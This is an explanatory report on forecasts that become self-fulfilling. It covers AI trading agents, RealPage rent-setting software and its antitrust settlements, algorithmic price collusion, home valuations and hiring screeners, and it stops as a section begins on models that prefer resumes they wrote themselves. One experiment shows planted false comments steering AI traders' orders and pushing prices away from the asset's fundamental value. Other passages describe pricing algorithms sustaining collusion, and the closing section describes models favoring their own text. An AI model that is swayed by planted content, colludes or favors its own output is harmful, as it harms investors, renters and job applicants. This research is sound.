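Simulations can show whether a shared answer was right, which outages can't, because the researcher sets the fundamental value. Ross and colleagues first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's response that the gap between price and fundamental value explained. The remaining variation was correlated across models, more strongly for pairs of more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Because of this correlation, averaging any number of these models would cancel only about as much of the remaining variation as averaging two independent traders. The trend with capability is less certain than the reported significance suggests, because it rests on seven models, each of which appears in six of the 21 pairs.

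They then simulated a market in one asset, whose fundamental value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The AI traders were all copies of one model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small Gemini model), and the other traders bought and sold at random. When the signal of the fundamental value was accurate, agreement among the AI traders was useful, and the price followed the fundamental value more closely as the share of AI traders grew. When all the traders were AI, the average gap between the two was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model.

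In another version, every agent also read eight comments each round, all falsely claiming that the signal overstated the asset's value by 25% to 30%. The gap now grew with the share of AI traders, until it was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The share of orders that moved the price toward the fundamental fell from 100% after neutral comments to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet after the false ones.

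Agents who believed that an underpriced asset was overpriced kept selling it, so the false comments would have looked partly right to anyone who judged them by the price. This is the clearest demonstration so far of AI traders moving a price toward a false claim, but it is an extreme case. The comments told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, no comment disagreed, and there were no arbitrageurs who knew the true value. Real news feeds are less uniform, though false stories can still mislead agents. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which 69% of fake news items reached a trading agent's decision and 26.7% changed its trade.

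Experiments by two Federal Reserve economists seem to point the other way. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) repeated a 2009 laboratory study of finance professionals, with four language models from 2024 and 2025 in the professionals' place. As in an information cascade, traders act in turn, and each gets a private hint, right 70% of the time, about whether an asset will be worth 0 or 100. *Herding*, which here means ignoring the hint to follow the majority, occurred in about 5% to 6% of the professionals' decisions and in none of the models' decisions.

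The models avoided herding partly because they ignored useful evidence. In one case, most earlier traders had bought and the price was 62. One model reasoned that the asset was worth 70 after a good hint and 30 after a bad one, so it would buy after a good hint and sell after a bad one. Given the earlier trades, the correct values were 96 and 83, so the model should have bought in either case. When Hansen and Lee guided the models toward the most profitable decision, the models herded in 47% of decisions and their average expected profit nearly quadrupled.

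This kind of independence would make AI traders less likely to copy each other into a bubble, but it offers no protection when they all have the same information. Each trader in Hansen and Lee's experiment had their own hint, while people who ask a chatbot about a share may all receive the same interpretation of the same news. Hansen and Lee's results are therefore compatible with those of Ross and colleagues, whose experiment gave the agents the same misleading comments.

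### Have any recommendations proved themselves right?

There is fairly strong evidence that ChatGPT affects when and how people trade, and some evidence that it makes share prices move together. Many users may only want a summary of the news, so this evidence doesn't show that a particular "buy" recommendation succeeded because people followed it.

The most direct test is Carlin and colleagues' record of AI models' daily stock picks. They collected the picks before the outcomes were known, so the models could not have learned the results in training. Portfolios of the picks earned no statistically significant abnormal returns, whether the researchers held the shares or traded them actively. If followers had pushed up the prices of the recommended shares, these portfolios should have beaten similar ones, at least for a while.

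This doesn't rule out a small effect. Share prices are noisy, and a 0.2% effect would be hard to detect in a short record. The test also compares each portfolio with shares of similar size, valuation and recent performance. If investors using chatbots were buying shares in all large, rising companies, the comparison shares would have gone up too, and the test would miss the effect.

Ecker and colleagues did find that abnormal returns were higher on days when AI answers about shares were more positive. But news of a jump in a company's share price is likely to make a chatbot's answers about the company more positive, so the price could have influenced the answers instead. This is more plausible because the models in Carlin and colleagues' study favored shares that had already risen.

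AI stock picks can also look accurate when nobody has followed them. Researchers often test trading agents on past prices, which the underlying model may have memorized during training. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which the agents' Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, fell by 51% to 62% once the test period went beyond the end of the training data. Some of the skill is probably genuine, because in another study they cite, a model trained only on text from before each test period reached 54% to 62% of the Sharpe ratios of two unrestricted models.

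To show that a recommendation was self-fulfilling, researchers would need to connect the AI's answer, the orders it caused and the price that followed. Each existing study has only part of this evidence. Baldinger can match answers to trades, but the customers mostly moved into funds whose prices they couldn't affect. Xiaoxue He has prices and anonymous trades, but no record of the AI's answers.

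The effect may also be small for now. According to Carlin and colleagues, models mostly pick large companies that get a lot of media attention. Shares in these companies attract the most arbitrageurs and other traders, so people who follow the advice have the least influence on their prices. Repeated recommendations of small, little-known companies would be much more likely to be self-fulfilling.

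## Rents and other prices set with shared software

A landlord who follows pricing software sets the rent directly, while an investor who follows a chatbot's stock tip can influence the stock's price only by trading against everyone else in the market. Most apartment-pricing software in the United States comes from RealPage, a Texas company whose programs recommend rents to building managers every day. A recommended rent is a forecast, because accepting it makes sense only if renters will pay it. Whether they will depends partly on what nearby landlords charge, and those landlords may be using the same program.

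### How a recommended rent becomes the going rent

Suppose all the buildings in a neighborhood are much alike, and a landlord's most profitable rent is $900 plus 40% of the average rent nearby. If every landlord charges $1,500, none of them gains by changing, because 900 + 0.4 × 1,500 = 1,500. Then all the landlords start using the same software, which sets every recommendation $30 too high. In the first month they charge the recommended $1,530. In the second month the software factors in the higher rents nearby and recommends 900 + 0.4 × 1,530 + 30, or $1,542. Rents keep climbing until they reach $1,550.

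A landlord who compares the recommendation with rents in similar buildings now finds that they match exactly. If the software had been $30 too low, rents would have settled at $1,450, and the recommendation would have matched them just as well. If everyone else charges $1,550, a single landlord would earn the most by charging $1,520, but would have to try that rent to find out.

If only half the buildings use the software, its users end up charging $1,540 and the others $1,510. The others raise their rents because their competitors' higher rents make it profitable, an effect called strategic complementarity. If the software's error later disappears, rents drift back to $1,500. Basing recommendations on rivals' rents can therefore spread and enlarge an error, but it can't keep rents high after the error is gone unless something else pushes them up.

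RealPage denies that its software simply follows rivals' rents. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a building's own supply and demand matter much more. The software uses pooled, anonymized rent data to help estimate the *elasticity* of demand, the percentage of demand a building loses when it raises rent by 1%.

The software's estimate of how demand responds to rent can also be self-fulfilling. Calder-Wang and Kim calculate that a typical building loses about 3% of its demand if it alone raises its rent by 1%, but that all the apartment buildings in their data would lose only about 1.3% if they did so together. Software that raises many rents at once and measures the response could therefore estimate a loss near 1.3%, which makes high rents look profitable. That estimate would be wrong for a building acting alone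 but would keep fitting the data as long as the buildings changed their rents together. Calder-Wang and Kim mention pricing experiments that coincide with competitors' as one of several ways rents could unintentionally become too high.

Accounts differ on how often landlords accept the recommendations. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a report that managers accept 80% to 90% of them, while RealPage has put the figure at less than half, according to Fortune (2025). The Justice Department alleged that RealPage pressed customers to turn on automatic acceptance. The White House Council of Economic Advisers noted in 2024 that the department also alleged managers had to give a separate business reason for each floor plan when they rejected a recommendation. Even a rejected recommendation can affect the rent. For example, a manager who would have charged $1,500 might see a recommendation of $1,600 and settle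 on $1,550.

Landlords have little reason to ask why the software works, because higher profits would satisfy them whether the gains came from good forecasts or from weaker competition. About 96.5% of RealPage's customers renewed in 2019.

### Three channels with different effects

The software may raise rents just by helping landlords respond faster to demand, so higher rents among its users don't prove that it weakens competition. In Calder-Wang and Kim's model, landlords without the software are slow to change their rents. When demand falls, their apartments stand empty at the old rent while users of the software cut rents and fill theirs. When demand grows, the users raise rents first. These faster changes make the market more efficient even when they make apartments more expensive.

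Shared software can also affect rents by pooling landlords' information, which could lower them. Doane, Froeb and colleagues argue in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* that landlords who know only their own vacancies set rents to suit average conditions. If they could see that rivals had empty apartments, they would cut rents to compete for the same tenants, and the rivals would respond. Doane and colleagues compare this to a store that cuts prices only in the zip codes closest to its competitor, which then has to match them. Better forecasts also give landlords less reason to keep an apartment empty in the hope of a higher-paying tenant.

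Joint profit maximization means choosing the rents that earn the software's users the most in total. When one building raises its rent, some of its tenants move to other buildings, and the owners of those buildings gain. An independent landlord ignores that gain, but software that counts it recommends a higher rent. The gap between the two rents grows with *penetration*, the share of the local market that uses the same software.

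The channels would affect users' rents and occupancy differently as more of the market adopts the software. The row on pooled data extends Doane and colleagues' argument, and the other rows come from Calder-Wang and Kim.

| Channel | Users' rents | Users' occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| Faster response, in a recession | Fall | Fall |
| Faster response, in a boom | Rise | Rise |
| Pooled data on vacancies | Fall | Rise |
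| Joint profit maximization | Rise | Fall |

In a recession, landlords who use the pricing software win tenants from landlords who are slow to lower their rents, so users gain less when few slow landlords are left. In a boom, slow landlords charge too little and fill their buildings, so users do better as the number of slow landlords shrinks. Only joint profit maximization, in which users set rents to maximize their combined profit, predicts higher rents together with emptier buildings.

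### What happened to rents from 2005 to 2019

Calder-Wang and Kim tested these predictions on apartment buildings in 50 US metropolitan areas. By 2019 their data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. They used archived industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles to identify which management companies used pricing software. About 25% of the buildings and 34% of the apartments had it by then. Across metropolitan areas, the share of buildings ranged from 3% in Milwaukee to 44% in Raleigh-Durham. In the city of Irvine, California, it was 92%.

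Until December 2017, two programs of similar size, RealPage's YieldStar and Rainmaker's LRO, dominated the market for rent-setting software. RealPage then bought LRO. In Seattle, the standard index of market concentration was 61 when based on who owned the buildings, but 2,796 when Calder-Wang and Kim based it on which software the buildings used. The Justice Department considers a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

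They first compared users with non-users among buildings of similar quality in the same metropolitan area. In 2009, during the recession, users charged about 4% less than they would have without the software. By 2015 they charged nearly 3% more, and their occupancy was 0.7 percentage points lower. The lower rents in 2009 are good evidence that users responded faster to the market, since coordination should never make rents fall. The evidence that users also filled more apartments that year is weaker. Their occupancy was 0.4 percentage points higher in the main estimate, which is not statistically significant, and no higher in a check based on management companies' exposure to the software in other cities.

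Calder-Wang and Kim then looked at each program's share of census tracts, which are small neighborhoods. Their estimates imply that increasing YieldStar's share of a tract from zero to 100% would raise its users' rents by about 4% and lower their occupancy by 4 percentage points. For LRO, the figures are about 7% and 5.6 points. The rival program's share made no significant difference. When they used larger areas defined by zip code, the results for YieldStar were no longer significant.

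Joint profit maximization predicts this pattern, but higher costs in neighborhoods where many landlords use the software could produce it too. The estimates for YieldStar also show almost no change in rental income, because the higher rents roughly offset the loss of tenants. Landlords would gain only by spending less on running their buildings.

### A test of how landlords set rents

Calder-Wang and Kim used a *conduct test* to separate the effects of costs and coordination on rents. A conduct test compares how well two assumptions about sellers' behavior fit prices. A rent is a cost plus a markup, and researchers can see the rent but not the cost. They can estimate how renters choose between apartments, then calculate the markup that would maximize each owner's own profit and the markup that would maximize the joint profit of everyone using the same software. Subtracting each markup from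 the rent gives two estimates of the cost, one for each assumption.

Suppose two apartments cost the same to run, but one rents for $50 more because it has fewer close substitutes. If the joint-profit model predicts a $50 difference in markup, it correctly implies equal costs. If the own-profit model predicts a difference of only $20, it leaves a $30 difference in cost unexplained. The test compares how strongly each model's unexplained costs are related to the similarity of rival buildings, which should affect markups but not costs.

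Calder-Wang and Kim ran the test on ten cities. A statistic above 1.96 favors joint profit maximization at the 5% level. For 2009–2017, the statistic was 2.2 for LRO users and 2.8 for YieldStar users in the paper's results table, and slightly higher for both in its text. For 2018–2019, after the merger, it was 1.5 for all users together, which favors neither model. They found no significant evidence that YieldStar and LRO users had coordinated with each other before the merger, but one of the ten versions of that test came close, at 1.92, so the result doesn't show that the two groups competed fully.

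The test identifies the better of two models, but both could be wrong. It also can't show how rents came to look coordinated. Calder-Wang and Kim never had access to the software, and their slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference carry the disclaimer "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing."

Faster response and coordination can also occur together. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that non-users' markups were 49% above the most profitable level in 2009–2011 and 29% below it in 2016–2019. In Seattle in 2009, when few buildings used the software, faster response lowered users' rents by more than coordination raised them, but by 2019 both were raising rents.

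### Why one estimate is $25 and another is $53

The paper, dated February 18, 2026, estimates that coordination raised rents by $25 a month per apartment in 2019. Six days later, the slides by Calder-Wang and Kim gave $53. Both figures come from the same table in the paper. The $25 figure applies if YieldStar users coordinated only with each other and LRO users did the same. The $53 figure applies if all of them coordinated as a single group after the merger, an assumption the slides don't mention.

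The lower figure is the better estimate for 2019. RealPage has said that the two programs had no access to each other's databases, and Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect of the merger on rents. Their test for the merged company was inconclusive. The $53 figure shows what could happen if one program set rents for all these buildings.

| Estimate | Per month | Share of rent | Total per year |
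|---|---|---|---|
| Calder-Wang and Kim, two separate groups, 2019 | $24.90 | 1.4% | $1.25 billion |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, one merged group, 2019 | $53.10 | 3.0% | $2.7 billion |
| Council of Economic Advisers, 2023 | $70 | 4% | $3.8 billion |

The totals for Calder-Wang and Kim are the monthly figure multiplied by 12 and by the 4.2 million apartments that used the software in 2023. The paper reports $1.5 billion for the lower estimate, but its inputs give $1.25 billion.

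The Council of Economic Advisers used newer rents but less detailed data. It approximated the elasticity of demand facing each program's users in each metropolitan area. It then calculated the markups those landlords would charge if they coordinated and if they set rents independently, and took the difference, which was more than $100 a month in six large areas. The council assumed that landlords were coordinating, based on an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study, so its $70 estimate is not independent evidence that they were.

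Both sets of researchers say their figures are probably lower bounds, because non-users would also raise their rents, as in the $1,510 example above. But this assumes that coordination took place, and if it didn't, the true effect could be zero.

### Would full buildings make coordination pointless?

Doane and colleagues accept roughly 1.5% of rent as the best published estimate of the effect, and explain why it is so far below the double-digit overcharges of a typical cartel. Apartment buildings have a fixed number of units and are usually nearly full, with US occupancy averaging 94.3% in February 2026. If a building raises its rent and ten tenants want to leave, a neighbor with 100 apartments and 94 tenants can take only six. Neighbors with so little space are weak competitors even when they act independently, so coordinating with them raises rents only a little.

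This could well be why the effect is small, but the explanation comes from simulations, not data on actual rents. Calder-Wang and Kim's test partly accounts for this by letting costs rise steeply as a building fills up. The effect is small as a percentage, but $24.90 a month adds up to about $300 a year for each apartment.

The further argument that sharing data lowers rents fits the evidence less well. If that were the main effect, occupancy should have risen and rents should have fallen as the software spread, but occupancy fell and rents rose. Data sharing may still have offset part of the rent increase. Froeb and his co-author Steven Tschantz disclose that they have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

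### What the settlements decided

Renters began suing RealPage and its customers in October 2022. The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six large landlords as defendants. In November 2025, RealPage agreed to settle with the Justice Department without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026).

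RealPage may no longer calculate rents with competitors' nonpublic data or train its models on active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). Doane and colleagues add that the data it does use must be at least 12 months old and that it may not model areas smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove features that limited rent decreases, and ProPublica reports that it will stop surveying landlords for nonpublic information.

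These limits should slow the loop but may not stop it. Year-old rents still reflect the recommendations made at the time, and an elasticity estimated from old data can be too low if rents across buildings were changing together then. The rule about rent decreases may matter more, because rents that are too high come back down only if the software allows decreases. Doane and colleagues object that the settlement removes the detailed, current data that would make landlords compete harder.

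The renters' cases ended mostly in settlements with landlords. On October 15, 2026, a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth $359,925,000, according to Hausfeld's *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*. The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed for RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. Angeion Group's official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists landlords and managers as the settling defendants, but not RealPage. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court "has not decided who is right or wrong."

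No court has therefore found that the software raised rents illegally. The settlement amount is a poor guide to the harm, since both sides settled to avoid the risk and cost of a trial. It comes to about $86 for each of 4.2 million apartments, or three and a half months at the estimated $24.90 a month. The litigation may not be over. Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks* reports that the Tennessee judge would consider objections from state attorneys general to the terms of a possible settlement. RealPage is also challenging New York's ban on algorithmic rent pricing.

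### Does everyone need the same message?

Landlords who use the same program get a separate recommended rent for each building. In *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether separate recommendations can still keep prices high. They had 129 people play a market game in groups of three for 25 rounds. Each person chose how much to produce at a cost of 1 per unit, and the price was 100 minus the group's total output. If each player maximized their own profit, they would produce 24.75 units each, for a price of 25.75. Maximizing the group's joint profit would mean producing only 16.5 units each, for a price of 50.50.

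Some groups got no advice. For the others, an algorithm calculated each person's best reply to what the other two had produced in the previous round. Depending on the group, it showed participants their own recommendation, the average for the group, or their own recommendation minus 8.25 units. Participants weren't told about the reduction. The table gives the last-round output implied by the researchers' regression, and the resulting price.

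| Advice | Output per person | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, biased toward low output | 21.5 | 35 |
| Individual, unbiased | 24.9 | 25 |
| Shared, unbiased | 27.5 | 18 |
| None | 27.7 | 17 |

Individual advice led to higher prices than shared advice, but prices were highest when the individual advice was deliberately biased, and no group received shared advice with the same bias. Without the bias, individual advice only brought people to the output expected of independent sellers, while people with shared advice produced more than that. The experiment therefore can't show that individual advice is better at keeping prices high. Rebholz and colleagues cite a price-setting experiment by Hunold and Werner in which shared recommendations biased toward the monopoly outcome did help sellers collude.

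The experiment does show that sellers don't need a common message. Each participant in the biased groups saw a different number, but all the numbers were biased in the same direction. Chatbots could have this effect too. Two shop owners who ask for pricing advice will describe different shops and get different prices, but both prices may be too high.

However, each person could earn more by departing from the biased advice while the others followed it. If all three settled into following it exactly, they would each produce about 20.6 units and earn 766 per round, compared with 613 for independent sellers. But someone who produced 28.9 units while the other two stayed at 20.6 would earn 834. A follower who checked the advice would therefore have found a reason to ignore it, unlike in the earlier example of a fund run, where checking would have shown that the advice was right. Biased pricing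 advice should last longest where users accept recommendations automatically or never try anything else.

### Algorithms that learn without a common adviser

Sellers with separate algorithms might also end up with high prices. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues published simulations in which pricing programs learned to collude using Q-learning, the trial-and-error method described earlier. In such cases, the threat of retaliation keeps prices high, not a shared recommendation.

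Suppose a seller earns $100 a day at the high price, $150 a day while undercutting a rival, and $60 a day once the rival cuts its price too. If the rival takes a week to react, undercutting earns the seller an extra $350 before the price war begins. If the rival's software reacts within an hour, the seller gains about $2, and the price war then costs it $40 a day. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of this research, lists fast punishment of price cuts among the ways algorithms can stabilize collusion. Another is that algorithms may be better at telling a rival's price cut from a drop in demand, which helps avoid needless price wars.

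Doane and colleagues doubt that this happens much in practice. They cite work suggesting that the algorithms have to be unusually similar and interact faster than real businesses do, and that coordination collapses when firms differ modestly in patience, data or software.

The best-known field evidence comes from German gas stations. Calder-Wang and Kim report that Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu found higher prices after stations adopted pricing algorithms in markets with two stations, but not where a station had no local competitor. Doane and colleagues put the increase in profit margins at about 28% where both stations had adopted algorithms. The increase probably came from weaker competition, because if the software had only improved forecasts of demand, stations without competitors should have benefited too.

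It is less clear whether those stations used the same pricing software. Assad and co-authors had no adoption records, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations priced. Calder-Wang and Kim knew which program each landlord used, and they found signs of coordination only among landlords using the same one. This suggests that the coordination came from the shared software, not from separate algorithms that had learned to cooperate.

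A ban on pooling competitors' data could weaken a common adviser, but it would do little about separate algorithms that react to public prices.

### Home valuations and sale prices

Zillow, a US property website, publishes automated valuations of individual homes, called Zestimates. Sellers and buyers can look up the same figure, so it is a public signal as well as a forecast of the sale price. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a 2023 study by Runshan Fu, Ginger Zhe Jin and Meng Liu showing that Zestimates influence people's behavior and affect both the listing and sale of homes.

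This makes Zestimates partly self-fulfilling. Suppose a home would sell for $400,000 without a published valuation, the Zestimate is $440,000, and the feedback strength is 0.3. The home then sells for $412,000, so the Zestimate seems to be off by $28,000 instead of $40,000.

The sale can also affect the valuations of other homes. If the $12,000 increase raises the Zestimate next door by $6,000, that home sells for $1,800 more, and the next one for $270 more. With these invented numbers, the error shrinks quickly from one sale to the next, and it would persist only if each sale passed on nearly all of it.

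Automated valuations that move prices do harm when they are wrong, but they can also correct older human biases. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a 2024 study by Lindsey Raymond, which found that algorithmic valuation closed historical racial gaps in housing values.

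## Hiring and job-seeking advice

An employer who turns away a good applicant usually never finds out, unlike a landlord who asks too much rent and ends up with empty apartments. Screening software makes a forecast about every applicant, but no one can check the forecasts for those who are rejected. A separate feedback loop arises when applicants write their resumes with a language model and employers use a similar model to read them.

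### Mistakes about people the employer never hired

Employers learn how well someone does a job only if they hire that person. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem because outcomes, or labels, exist only for the cases that an earlier decision selected. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that evaluators must therefore judge a new decision system using data that the old one produced.

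Suppose 1,000 applicants have an unbroken work history and another 1,000 have a gap in theirs. In each group, 600 would do the job well. The screener is less likely to recommend applicants with gaps, and the employer hires everyone the screener does recommend.

| | No gap | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would do well | 600 | 600 |
| Hired | 500 | 50 |
| Hired and do well | 400 | 40 |
| Rejected, but would have done well | 200 | 560 |

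The employer sees that 440 of its 550 hires do well. That is 80%, compared with 60% if it had hired at random. The success rate is also 80% both for hires with gaps and for hires without them, so the screener looks fair as well as accurate. But it rejected 560 of the 600 able people with gaps, and only 56.5% of its decisions on all 2,000 applicants were right. Retraining it on the hires' performance won't reveal this, because the employer has no performance data for the 950 rejected people with gaps. As in a self-confirming equilibrium, the screener's predictions are consistent with all the observed outcomes.

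A screener's forecast about how well the applicants it rejects would do the job is untested rather than self-fulfilling. It becomes self-fulfilling if developers train or grade the screener on who gets the job instead of who does it well, because rejecting an applicant makes the forecast "this person will not be hired" come true.

Training on existing staff can have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company pymetrics built screeners that scored applicants on how they played online games. For each job, pymetrics used at least 50 current employees as examples of whom to look for, and random people from its database as examples of whom to avoid. If an employer later retrained such a screener on staff the screener had helped select, the resemblance between these newer staff and earlier staff would seem to confirm the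 original choice of whom to look for.

### Interviewing people the model is unsure about

The obvious remedy is to give a chance to some of the applicants whose prospects are uncertain. Suppose a model estimates one applicant's chance of success at between 55% and 65%, and another's at between 30% and 80% because its data include few similar people. A conventional screener picks the first applicant, whose average is higher. A screener designed for *exploration* may pick the second, who could turn out to be much better and whose result would help it assess similar people later.

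Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built a resume screener of this kind and tested it on a Fortune 500 firm's recruiting data for professional services jobs. Compared with the firm's existing practice, it chose interviewees who were more likely to be hired and more demographically diverse. Conventional machine learning also raised hiring rates, but it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. In simulations where applicants' prospects changed over time, the exploring screener was better at learning about the change.

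These results show that an algorithm can find good applicants whom a firm would have overlooked. However, the hiring rate measures the firm's decisions after interviews, not job performance. If interviewers undervalue a group, its members will still look weak by this measure.

Evidence on algorithms that don't explore is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues cite studies in which following an algorithm's recommendations led to better or less traditional hires, but also one in which people discriminated more when given algorithmic recommendations.

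### Low expectations that become accurate

Exploration can correct a false belief about a group, but it doesn't help if employers have made the belief true by acting on it. In 1993, the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed how this could happen even when two groups have equal ability. Employers can't observe whether applicants have trained for a job, so they rely on imperfect tests and on what they expect of each group. Those expectations affect how much each group's members gain from training.

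This example uses invented numbers to illustrate Coate and Loury's mechanism. Getting the job is worth $10,000, and the cost of training is spread evenly across people from $0 to $10,000. Trained people clearly pass the employer's test 30% of the time, and untrained people clearly fail it 80% of the time. All other results are unclear. The employer hires someone with an unclear result only if that person is at least 75% likely to have trained.

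| | High expectations | Low expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Share the employer expects to have trained | 80% | 30% |
| Chance that someone with an unclear result has trained | 93% | 60% |
| Does an unclear result lead to a job? | Yes | No |
| Chance of a job with training | 100% | 30% |
| Chance of a job without training | 20% | 0% |
| Average gain from training | $8,000 | $3,000 |
| Share who train | 80% | 30% |

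Both expectations are exactly right. If the employer hired a random sample from the second group to check, it would find that only 30% had trained. More data would make a screener more confident in treating the two groups differently, even though the groups started out identical.

Career advice can be accurate for the same reason. Suppose a chatbot tells someone whose training would cost $5,000 not to train. If that person is in the group facing low expectations, this is good advice, because training would gain them only $3,000 on average. But if everyone in the group with training costs between $3,000 and $8,000 heard and believed the opposite advice, and employers knew it, 80% of the group would train and the opposite advice would also be right.

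Coate and Loury also found that a hiring quota doesn't necessarily end the cycle, because employers may meet it by lowering the standard for the group so far that its members have little reason to train. Their model shows that low expectations can sustain themselves, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

### The same people rejected everywhere

When employers screen applicants separately, someone whom one employer misjudges can still get a job at another. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied what happens when many employers rely on the same algorithm, which is called *algorithmic monoculture*. Bommasani and co-authors asked in 2022 whether shared algorithms lead to the same people being rejected everywhere. Models from different companies could also have this effect if their errors are correlated.

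Bommasani and colleagues' 2026 study tested the idea with pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022. The data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused the results for later applications. One poor result could therefore count against an applicant at several employers.

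On average, pymetrics did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation at all, and among those who applied to ten, 4% got none. If each application had an independent 41.8% chance of failing, those figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. These estimates are rough because rejection rates varied widely between positions. But the researchers accounted for each position's actual rejection rate and still found significantly more people without any recommendation than chance would predict.

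Bommasani and colleagues also analyzed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections by different companies were no more related than chance would predict. But those applicants were fictitious, and the researchers had made them about equally appealing apart from traits such as race, gender and age. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers who judged them independently would often reject the same ones. The contrast with pymetrics therefore probably exaggerates the effect of the shared vendor, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality.

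When pymetrics ran a sample of applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got recommendations from at least 52. But a recommendation only gets an applicant to a human recruiter, and people don't apply for every job. If applicants picked positions at random from a realistic set, they would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

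Averages across employers can also hide unequal treatment. US guidelines treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than four-fifths of the most-selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, which is well within the limit. But Bommasani and colleagues found that 10.6% of individual positions with enough data failed the test for Black applicants. These positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications.

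### From rejection to a gap in the resume

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that a shared screener doesn't increase the number of people without jobs. If five employers use the same ranking of ten applicants, the first hires the top applicant, the second hires the next, and so on. Five people are left without a job, the same number as if each employer had its own ranking, but the shared ranking changes which five.

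This is a good answer to the claim that shared screening by itself causes unemployment, but it matters a great deal whether the same people miss out every time. Suppose ten people compete every year for five one-year jobs. If employers always use the same ranking, five of them never work. If employers use a new, unrelated ranking each year, a given person has about a 3% chance of going five years without work. Half of the group is out of work each year in both cases, but many people have long gaps in their work history only when the ranking stays the same.

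A gap in employment can then count as a reason for the next rejection. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that longer unemployment reduces the chance of an interview, and evidence that it can damage people's health and discourage them from looking for work. An arbitrary rejection could lead to a gap, then to further rejections, and eventually to a real loss of ability. By then, the original forecast that this person would make a poor employee may be correct, although it would have been wrong if someone had hired them at the start. The pymetrics data end with the recommendation, so they can't show how often this happens.

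### Mobley v. Workday

The main US court case about shared screening software is against Workday, whose programs are used by more than 11,500 organizations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He alleges that companies using Workday's AI tools rejected him more than 100 times and accepted none of his applications, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Some rejections allegedly arrived within hours.

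A long run of rejections doesn't show what caused it. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had the same independent chance, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offers. With so many applications, some people would be rejected 100 times in a row by chance, and more would if they applied for unusually competitive jobs.

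In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective age discrimination claim over Workday's software. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Lin thought common evidence could establish the software's effect on older applicants, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

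An amended complaint in the case also alleged in March 2026 that Workday's tools used employment gaps and medical leave as data points (HR Dive, 2026). In June, Lin refused to dismiss the claim that such gaps can be a proxy for disability (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Workday says its technology assesses only qualifications.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to reject the plaintiffs' request for a class action and to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes its arguments. Workday says two companies built the three disputed features with different data, and each employer decides whether and how to use them. If so, many applicants may not have faced the same screener. Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or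 silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

Comparing employers with and without the software is the right way to find out whether it matters, but the comparison should measure how often similar applicants got through in each group. Finding rejection and silence in both groups is weak evidence, because most applications end that way anyway. Workday says the data contain no information on applicants' ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation. The plaintiffs also can't see the company's own bias tests, because a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects them, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

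The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. It will hear both of Workday's motions on March 9, 2027.

### Models that prefer their own resumes

The second loop involves the text of the resume. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether language models favor resumes they wrote themselves. The researchers started with 2,245 resumes that people wrote before language models were widely used. Nine models each read the resumes without their opening summaries and wrote new summaries of 30 to 80 words. Each model then saw only its own summary and the human one, in random order, and picked the stronger candidate.

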